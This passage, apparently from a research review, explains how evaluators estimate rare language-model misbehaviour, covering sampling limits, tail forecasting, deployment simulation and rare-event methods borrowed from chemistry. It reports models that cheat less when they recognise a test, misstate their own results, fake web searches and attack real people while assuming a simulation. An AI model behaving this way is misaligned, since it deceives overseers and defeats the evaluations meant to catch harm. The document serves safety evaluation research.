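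The rule assumes that the grader never misses a case. If the grader catches only a fraction s of cases, the chance of detecting one in each completion falls from p to sp, and the ceiling on p rises to 3/(sn). With a grader that catches one case in ten, 10,000 clean completions give the same ceiling as 1,000 checked by a grader that misses nothing.

### Two models with the same average

Each prompt has its own probability of eliciting the behaviour, and p is the average of these probabilities over the prompts in the test. One model can be much harder to test than another with the same average.

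Suppose two models each misbehave once in a million completions on average. In the even model, every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk. In the trigger model, one prompt in a million always produces the behaviour and the others never do. An evaluator picks 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send and draws 1,000 completions of each. The evaluator has a 63 percent chance of seeing the even model misbehave, but only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the trigger model do so, because at least one of the 1,000 prompts must be a trigger. Drawing more than one completion per prompt doesn't improve the odds for the trigger model, since a given prompt either always produces the behaviour or never does.

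| How the evaluator spends a million completions | Chance of catching the even model | Chance of catching the trigger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000,000 completions | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 completions each | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 prompts, 1 completion each | 63% | 63% |

Users mostly send different prompts and get one completion for each, as in the last row. A billion such queries would therefore produce about 1,000 cases from either model.

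In general, if the evaluator draws m prompts with k completions each, and q is the elicitation probability of a prompt, the chance of a miss is

(average of (1 − q)^k over all prompts)^m

When k is 1, only the average of q matters. For any larger k, the behaviour is harder to detect if the risk varies across prompts than if the same average risk is spread evenly. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a behaviour exists should use a new prompt for every completion, but a single completion gives very little information about the risk of its prompt.

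The evaluator misses the behaviour in the trigger model because the tests use the wrong conditions, not because of a barrier. A biochemist would make the same mistake by studying a protein in water when it takes the shape of interest only in alcohol. Changing the solvent changes the free energies, so in water the shape has almost no population and even a perfect sampler would almost never find it. A barrier could matter if the evaluator searched for the trigger by editing one prompt a little at a time, because that search would be a local sampler. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can fail to find the best prompt, and can also find prompts too unusual to occur in practice.

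### How unevenly real models spread their risk

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five small open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 completions at temperature 1. They used another language model, trained for the task, to classify which answers were harmful.

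| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the rise may come from the switch from greedy decoding to temperature 1, and part from the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 completions per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63 percent of the requests in the right-hand column through errors alone. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Unless it errs much more often on Llama's answers, most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B must be real.

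For most of these requests, then, Llama-3.1-8B behaves a little like the even model, with a small risk that many completions eventually expose. But the risk also varies a great deal with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of 309 of the requests, with no attempt to trick the model under test. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of 1.3 in ten million as originally worded, and of 0.28 in the most dangerous paraphrase. A thousand completions of the original would catch the behaviour about once in 8,000 tries, while ten completions of the paraphrase would catch it 96 percent of the time. (Nobody can count cases at one in ten million directly, so the group used importance sampling, a rare-event method that belongs to the next section.)

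Those figures compare the original wording with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical change of wording matters less. Even so, an evaluator who tests only one wording of each request learns little about how the model will respond when other people word it differently, however many completions the evaluator samples.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from near misses

A model that passes on every test prompt may still come closer to failing on some prompts than on others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use these differences to forecast what behaviour a much larger set of prompts will elicit.

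They start by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and turning it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

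ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares and extend the line. One prompt in n should then score above

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in ten has an elicitation probability above 10^−8 and one in a hundred has one above 10^−4. The exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 1,000 should then exceed 10^−2, one in 10,000 should exceed 10^−1, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 0.3. An evaluator whose worst prompt out of 1,000 fails once in a hundred completions could therefore forecast that wider use will include prompts that fail about a third of the time.

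From the same line, the group forecast three quantities. One is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Another is the share of prompts above a chosen threshold. The third is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets one completion:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the detection formula with a separate probability for each prompt. It can approach 1 even if every single p is small.

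The main experiment used requests for forbidden information on 19 topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. To save compute, the group usually calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, written in advance, instead of sampling answers. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, for two Claude models and the two base models Anthropic had made them from. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

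| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, which is large but smaller than the baseline's factor of about 250. The individual errors vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated 34 percent of the time and the baseline 72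 percent.

A model can give the same harmful information in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. The group ran a smaller test of its forecasts for harmful answers in any wording, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. It drew 100 or 500 completions from each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

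They also tried the method on prompts with no harmful intent. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that might, for example, set a model up as a sales assistant or a health adviser, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method had only a small advantage in the cases where a developer would need it.

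In all of these experiments, the test prompts and the prompts representing deployment came from the same source, and the deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. The forecast depends on the assumption that test and deployment queries follow the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say that they did not study what happens when it fails.

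Test and deployment prompts must come from the same distribution, but that isn't enough for the method to work. In nearly every random sample of a thousand prompts from the trigger model's users, all the prompts would have an elicitation probability of zero, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from. The method works when elicitation probability rises gradually towards the dangerous prompts and the test prompts already show the start of that rise.

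### When the dangerous prompts are of a different kind

In their critique *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from having only a few high scores, which tends to push the forecast up. Another comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line and too high if they climb more slowly. A third arises when a kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

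They tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, by forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one of the worse examples, a line fitted to 250 messages underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

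In contrast, Jones and colleagues found that 34 percent of forecasts were underestimates. The difference is most likely due to the prompts. One model wrote all of Jones's prompts on a given subject from a single instruction, so they were probably much alike, and with such prompts noise would mainly raise the forecasts. Real messages are more varied. But the two experiments also used different models and behaviours, so we can't tell from them how often the forecast would fail in practice.

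Schwarzer and Niekum then deliberately built a case that breaks the assumption. The prompts are attempts to extract a secret password from a model. Most follow ordinary templates, but 0.32 percent end in a string that a program has optimised to defeat this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test prompts also came only from the mildest family of templates, and the deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error in log-probability rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error about doubled.

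A better curve cannot fix this, because no curve can reliably predict a model's scores on rare prompts if its scores on common ones carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tuned it until the straight line fitted, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made the leaks much rarer. But their training needs a large sample of deployment-like prompts, including the rare kinds, so it cannot help with a kind of prompt that the developer has never seen.

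Angell and colleagues objected instead to the original method's reliance on the probability of a hand-written answer. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer, then used 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the other 70 percent, with good results. This was a mild test, because the forecast reached only a little beyond the size of the test set. The split was also random, and with 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request must have had paraphrases in both groups.

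### Checking forecasts against real use

A developer that already has users can take test prompts from their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an older model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders checked these replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after the release, checked the new model's answers in real conversations. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

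Forecast and observed rates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation did less well against a simple forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, the most recent of the models, it was closer to the observed rate than that forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories.

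The team's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations, which removed any difference in prompts. The large errors remained, so the main cause was that the simulated software did not match the real software closely enough. With a perfect match, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

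This moderately supports the assumption of one distribution. The prompts that ChatGPT users send changed between releases, but not enough to make forecasts unreliable for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 turns. The study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. It also regenerated only one answer at a time, so it would not show behaviours that appear only late in a run.

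It also provides little information about much rarer behaviours. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. By the detection formula, the chance of catching it is about 10 percent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes an estimator for such cases. A small change in the prompts can also do the most harm when behaviours are rare. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

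### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator may cover every topic that users raise and still write prompts that look like a test. If the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the prompt's appearance affects the elicitation probability, much as the solvent affects the probability that a protein takes a given shape.

Models can usually tell whether they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copy labelled 99 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name made many of the tests recognisable.

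It is easier for a model to identify a test when asked than to think of the possibility unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 remarked that it was in an alignment test, one that checks for unwanted intentions, in 27 percent of the tests for scheming and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. Newer models raise the possibility more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

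None of these figures shows that recognition changes what a model does. On that, the evidence from 2026 points in more than one direction.

The clearest case of a test hiding a behaviour comes from a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In an environment that invites cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. With a line added at the start to identify the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A test of ten runs would miss the cheating less than 2 percent of the time at a rate of 34 percent, but almost half the time at 7 percent. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

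peralice also nearly overlooked some cheating that a grader had caught. The model's account of its solutions seemed so honest that the grader's flags looked like mistakes, until a closer reading showed that the numbers it gave were not the ones in its code.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six handled these situations correctly less often in the tests. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure made a large difference, improving its behaviour if the description was correct and worsening it if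 the description was false. This suggests that the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for, and that a wrong guess can make a test overstate a problem.

A model can also become less restrained when it believes a situation is artificial. During one of the UK institute's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

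For most models, nobody has published how much, or in which direction, behaviour changes when the model suspects a test. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the network for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and in 43 percent of the transcripts it linked such signs to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

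Without such an estimate, the rule of three gives a ceiling for behaviour in tests and none for behaviour in use. In the worst case, a model never shows the behaviour when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction g of the tests, the ceiling becomes

3 / ((1 − g) × n)

At g = 0.99, 10,000 clean completions rule out only rates above 3 percent, instead of all rates above 0.03 percent. At g = 1 they rule out no rate, and running more of the same tests will not help.

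Making the tests harder to recognise helps. In the simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues built from real ones, the copy of GPT-5.2 treated the conversation as a possible evaluation 5.1 percent of the time, about as often as in real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the evaluator has to imitate the files, websites and other software they use. In a trial with OpenAI's own programming agents, a second model simulated the software. When the second model had only the conversation to work from, a third model could usually distinguish the simulated work from the real work. Once the second model also had the original code, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to the network, the third model did no better than chance.

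## Do rare-event methods from molecular simulation work on language models?

Even a realistic test can be too small to catch a very rare behaviour. Chemists have the same problem with molecular events that would take years to appear in an ordinary simulation. Since the 1970s, they have dealt with it by biasing the simulation so that the rare state appears often, then correcting the results for that bias.

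Several groups have applied these methods to language models. On very small models, the methods can estimate probabilities too low for direct sampling to estimate with the same compute. There is less evidence for larger models. Some of the methods also use a local sampler, which can get trapped in a way that drawing each answer afresh from the model cannot.

### How chemists reach rare states

The basic correction is called importance sampling. Let p be the distribution of interest and q another distribution, under which the event is more common. The program draws from q and calculates

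probability of the event = average of p(x)/q(x) over the draws, counting 0 for each draw x that does not show the event

If q makes an outcome 1,000 times as likely as p does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The resulting estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every outcome in the event. The Boltzmann generators described earlier use the same kind of weights.

In umbrella sampling, chemists get q by adding an artificial energy to the molecule's own. The added energy often acts like a spring, holding the molecule near one stage of the change they are studying. They run several simulations, each held near a different stage. They know the added energy exactly, so they can divide out its effect, and neighbouring simulations overlap, so they can join the results into one curve.

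Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs copies of the molecule at different temperatures. From time to time the program proposes that two copies swap conformations, and it accepts with probability

min(1, exp((1/kT₁ − 1/kT₂)(E₁ − E₂)))

This rule leaves the distribution at each temperature unchanged. The hot copy crosses barriers easily, so the swaps bring conformations to the cold copy from wells it would have taken very long to reach alone.

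Transition path sampling works on whole trajectories. It starts with one trajectory in which the rare change happens, cuts it at a random moment and simulates a new continuation from there. If the change still happens, the new trajectory usually replaces the old one.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into stages. The program starts many copies of a simulation, keeps those that pass a first threshold, duplicates them to restore the original number, and repeats this with a higher threshold. The probability of the event is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. If one copy in ten passes each of six thresholds, the event has a one-in-a-million probability, yet a run with 1,000 copies has about 100 survivors at every stage.

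### Making children's stories hard to read

Transition path sampling suits language models because a model generates text in order, as a simulation generates a trajectory. Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, tried it on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million weights trained on simple children's stories. Their main prompt introduces an animal in a forest and stops partway through the word "rhinoceros", and the model then generates 100 tokens.

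The group wanted to know how often this model writes something too difficult for a child. They scored each text with the automated readability index:

φ = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

Text that scores 1 suits a child of five or six, and text that scores 14 suits a university student. The group capped the score at 15. In a second experiment, the group used the logarithm of the completion's probability as φ, to pick out unusually predictable or unpredictable text.

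They then sampled from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

p_λ(x) = exp(−λφ(x)) × p(x) / Z(λ)

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for the completion x, λ sets the strength of the bias, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores. The tilt favours a text that scores 10 points higher by a factor of 2.7 when λ = −0.1 and by a factor of about 22,000 when λ = −1.

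The model cannot write from this distribution token by token, because the score depends on the finished text. The group therefore used a Markov chain. The program takes the current completion, picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model write a new ending. It accepts the new text with probability

min(1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)))

The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule. The tilted distribution weights each ending in proportion to the model's probability for it, but the model already proposes endings in that proportion, so the rule only has to correct for the change in score. The method therefore needs only text from the model, and an outside researcher could run it through an ordinary online service.

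The bias rose in ten stages of 40,000 steps each. Ten chains moved towards difficult text and ten towards easy text, for a total of 8 million proposals. Each proposal took about 50 new tokens on average, or about 400 million in all. For comparison, the group drew 4.2 million completions directly, which took 420 million tokens.

To recover the model's own distribution, they pooled the completions from the biased runs with 200,000 direct ones and gave each the weight

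w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k × exp(−λ_k φ(x)) / Z(λ_k)]

where α_k is the share of the pool that came from runs with bias λ_k. The sum measures how strongly the pool over-represents x. Nobody knows the values of Z in advance. But each Z(λ) equals the average of exp(−λφ) over the model's own distribution, and the weighted pool provides an estimate of that average. A program adjusts all the Z values together until they agree with the averages calculated from them. Chemists call this procedure MBAR, short for multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It works only if runs with neighbouring biases produce some of the same scores, since otherwise nothing fixes the size of one run's probabilities relative to the next.

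A single hit among the 4.2 million direct completions corresponds to a probability of about one in four million, so direct sampling could not estimate probabilities much smaller than that. The combined runs estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, though the paper does not give a single figure for the gain, and they covered reading scores well above those in the training stories. On four other prompts, the biased runs also reached further into the tails than direct sampling, with one exception.

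These far estimates are rough, and there are no direct counts to check them against. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some of the estimates changed by almost 100%. They think the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which is still a large improvement on a count of zero.

### When the search itself gets stuck

The texts that scored as hardest to read were nonsense. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", with the syllable "ru" repeated for dozens of tokens. The readability formula counts such a string as one very long word and gives it a very high score. The model also assigns the text a fairly high probability, although nothing like it appeared in training, apparently because the model falls back on repetition when a text is far from familiar material.

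Chains with a strong bias towards high scores often got stuck in such text. If the cut falls late in the text, the model will probably continue with "ru", and the score hardly changes. After an early cut, the model may return to an ordinary story, but that scores far lower, so the program rarely accepts it when the bias is strong. The program accepts a drop of 10 points about once in 22,000 proposals with λ = −1, compared with more than a third of the time with λ = −0.1. Early cuts are also uncommon, since only 5 percent of cuts fall within the first five of 100 tokens.

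The chain can therefore move freely among repetitive texts while hardly ever leaving them, as a protein moves within a well. The energy-landscape picture properly applies here because the chain is a local sampler that satisfies detailed balance, and the biased distribution has high-probability regions separated by improbable text along the routes the moves allow. But the researchers created this barrier by choosing the bias and the moves. People who ask the model for a story get a fresh draw from the unbiased distribution and never encounter the barrier.

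The trap can still distort the search's results. A chain that produces only "rururu" misses other kinds of hard-to-read story, such as one endless sentence, so it may underestimate how probable difficult text is overall.

The published algorithm also never cuts before the first token of the completion, so a chain always keeps that token. This probably matters little when the prompt breaks off mid-word, because the next token is then almost fully determined. In the earlier example of a model that writes either AAAA or BBBB, however, a chain with this restriction would never get from one to the other.

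To detect trapping, the group compared the chains that had the same bias. They discarded all the samples at that bias if the chains differed too much from one another, relative to the variation within each chain. This test misses trapping if every chain has ended up in repetitive text, because the chains will then agree. Baker and Agard's test for trapped proteins follows the same logic and has the same weakness.

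Dorman and colleagues suggest replica exchange as a remedy but did not try it. Chains with weak and strong biases would run side by side and occasionally swap texts, so a stuck chain could receive an ordinary story and start again. They also suggest using models that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends. In the experiment, they relied on milder measures, such as the cap on the readability score, which helped. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a maximum bias of about 1 divided by the largest expected score.

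### Searching for an input instead of an answer

The search can also run over prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a random input makes a model output a chosen target token. They set up the problem so that they could check their answers. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the top-scoring token as the output, so the only randomness was in the input. Each input was a string of about 20 to 35 tokens drawn independently from a fixed list of, for example, pieces of hexadecimal numbers or Spanish words.

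They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each of eight kinds, and picked targets with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could then run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times, and direct sampling would usually find no instance of the target in that many runs.

One of their methods takes a random walk through the inputs. It samples from the distribution

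q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x) / T)

where M_t(x) is the model's raw score for the target token t and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. At each step, the program picks one position in the input and uses the gradient of the score to propose a replacement token there. It accepts or rejects the new input by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the general form of the rule that Dorman and colleagues used. A simpler method keeps the tokens independent but shifts the probability of each one towards those that raise the score.

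Both methods then average the importance-sampling weights, and only inputs that produce the target contribute to the average. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. This happened often for the rarest targets, even though their true probability was positive. We therefore can't tell from a zero estimate whether the output is rare or the search failed to find it.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that changes unpredictably whenever any part of the input changes. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, because a near miss doesn't show what to change. But it is easy to estimate the probability of that code as 2^−256 by treating the output as random. In such a case, a failed search provides almost no information about the probability.

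For this reason, Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find a successful input. The better one uses the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from just before the model turns them into token scores. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. In their tests, the input searches were more accurate than this method.

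### Climbing towards the event in stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. Their method also works on the final activations, a list of 512 numbers. They define s as the target token's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other token. The model outputs the target when s is positive.

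The program starts with 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs. It sets the first threshold so that about 40 percent of them pass, deletes the rest and duplicates the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then makes 900 small random changes to each set, rejecting any change that takes s below the threshold. After that it sets a higher threshold and repeats the process. If L₀, L₁ and so on are the successive thresholds, with L₀ low enough for everything to pass, the estimate is

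P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_last)

With 40 percent passing each time, a probability of 10^−5 takes about 13 levels and one of 10^−9 about 23.

The comparison between methods depends on how errors are scored. The Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, which needs the true probabilities and makes the zero estimates positive. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and has a parameter α that sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. At α = 2, the loss is larger for the low estimate. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input, and lower is better. Losses are comparable only between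 methods at the same α.

| Model and α | Splitting | Extrapolation | Input searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 17 | 67 | 225 and 456 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 51 | 54 | 443 and 453 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 28 | 47 | 380 and 707 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 670 | 8 | 84,000 and 312,000 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 20,500 | 2,000 | 285,000 and 338,000 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 4,500 | 860 | 279,000 and 538,000 |

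When overestimates and underestimates count equally, splitting is clearly more accurate than extrapolation on two models and roughly as accurate on the third. When underestimates count more, extrapolation scores better on all three, because it usually overestimates and this loss penalises overestimates only lightly. Splitting's estimates are sometimes too low by a factor of a thousand or more. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

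The input searches came last in both settings because the scoring now heavily penalizes estimates of zero. They had come first in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The fitted curve accounts for part of that reversal, and Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published extrapolation code, which improved extrapolation's results.

The largest underestimates from splitting occurred mainly with hexadecimal inputs and could have been a sign of trapping. Parulekar and Liu found that the scores of successive samples lost most of their correlation after about 9 to 13 of the 900 changes, so the sampler was moving well within each level. That alone would not exclude a trap, but another test points to a different cause. The method has to assume a distribution for the activations, fitted to 65,536 random inputs. With a bell curve, the estimates for 11 of 12 test tokens were at least a thousand times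 too low. With the paper's usual curve, which makes extreme values more likely, this happened for one token, and with a curve that makes them even more likely, it happened for none. The sampler seems to have explored the assumed distribution properly, but that distribution gave too little probability to the activations that mattered.

Another problem with working on activations is that some of those the program reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as extrapolation. The benchmark itself is uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a probability of 10^−9 is estimated from about four hits in 4.3 billion runs. Without the noisiest targets, splitting kept its advantage mainly among the rarer remaining targets, and it no longer beat extrapolation overall on every model.

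### A yes-or-no label gives no slope

Unlike many safety labels, readability and token scores rise gradually on the way to the rare event. Suppose a grader can only mark an answer as safe (φ = 0) or unsafe (φ = 1), and an evaluator uses this label in the tilted distribution. Starting from a safe answer, nearly every proposal is also safe, so φ_new − φ_old is zero and the program accepts it. The bias has no effect until the chain reaches an unsafe answer. If one in a million of the model's answers is unsafe, the search needs on the order of a million proposals to find one, much as direct sampling would. Splitting fails in the same way, because φ has no values between 0 and 1 to use as intermediate thresholds.

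The landscape in this case is flat with a single hole, like the golf course in Levinthal's problem. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend a graded proxy, such as the number of words in an answer that suggest it may be unsafe.

However, a search favours outputs that score highly on its proxy, even if they don't show the behaviour of interest. A search guided by a word list would favour answers full of alarming words and could miss harmful instructions written in calm technical language. The readability experiment had a version of this problem, since the score rose without the text becoming difficult to read in any ordinary sense.

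Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how much a poor guide can impair weighted ensemble sampling. This method is a relative of splitting that biophysicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Applied to a language model, it starts many answers at once, each weighted with an equal share of the total probability. After every few tokens, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups by some measure of progress, which is the guide. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and deletes answers in crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimated probability of the behaviour is the combined weight of the finished answers that show it.

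The model samples every token from its normal probabilities, and the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups. A bad grouping makes the estimates vary more between runs. The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-33M with a prompt about a mysterious cabinet, for which an automatic classifier labels about 1.2 stories in 100,000 as toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples. The first row of the table is calculated from the detection formula, and the other rows are measured.

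| How the program grouped unfinished stories | Runs that returned zero | Samples needed, compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping (direct sampling) | 84% | the same |
| At random | 91% | 5.6 times as many |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 6% | 2.6 times as many |
| By the model's activations at first, then by toxicity | 3% | about half as many |

An evaluator who ran the method once with random groups would most likely get an estimate of zero and might conclude that the model doesn't write toxic stories. The average over many runs is still right, because the occasional runs that find a toxic story give estimates that are far too high, which offset the zeros.

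Grouping by toxicity rarely gave an estimate of zero, but the estimates varied so much that direct sampling would have been more efficient. The classifier scores only the text written so far, and the first few tokens of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic. The model's activations apparently carry some information about where the story is going. Using that information gave only about a twofold gain, and the estimates from separate runs typically differed from their average by more than the average.

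### Attempts on larger models

Angell and colleagues avoid the missing slope by changing the model that writes the answers. They collect safe and unsafe examples, subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the target model's activations as it writes. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful answers much more common. A yes-or-no judgement of each answer is then enough, and importance sampling corrects for the steering, with the original model as p and the steered one as q. This method let the group estimate the very small elicitation probabilities in the paraphrase experiment described earlier.

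Steering must be strong enough that harmful answers are no longer rare, but not so strong that the steered model writes harmful answers the original would hardly ever write, since these add almost nothing to the estimate. Angell and colleagues tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one whose answers came closest to the original model's own harmful answers. With 1,000 steered completions per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Over all their tests, which included flattery and made-up facts on two of the models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

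Each steered completion is an independent draw, so no chain can get stuck, but the method can still miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives and the steered model seldom writes. The omission would not show up in the weights on the other answers, just as it did not when a Boltzmann generator left out an energy well. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was exactly zero with the original wording and 0.14 with the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases. The true probability for the original wording may be close to zero, but a direct count of 10,000 completions is too small to confirm this.

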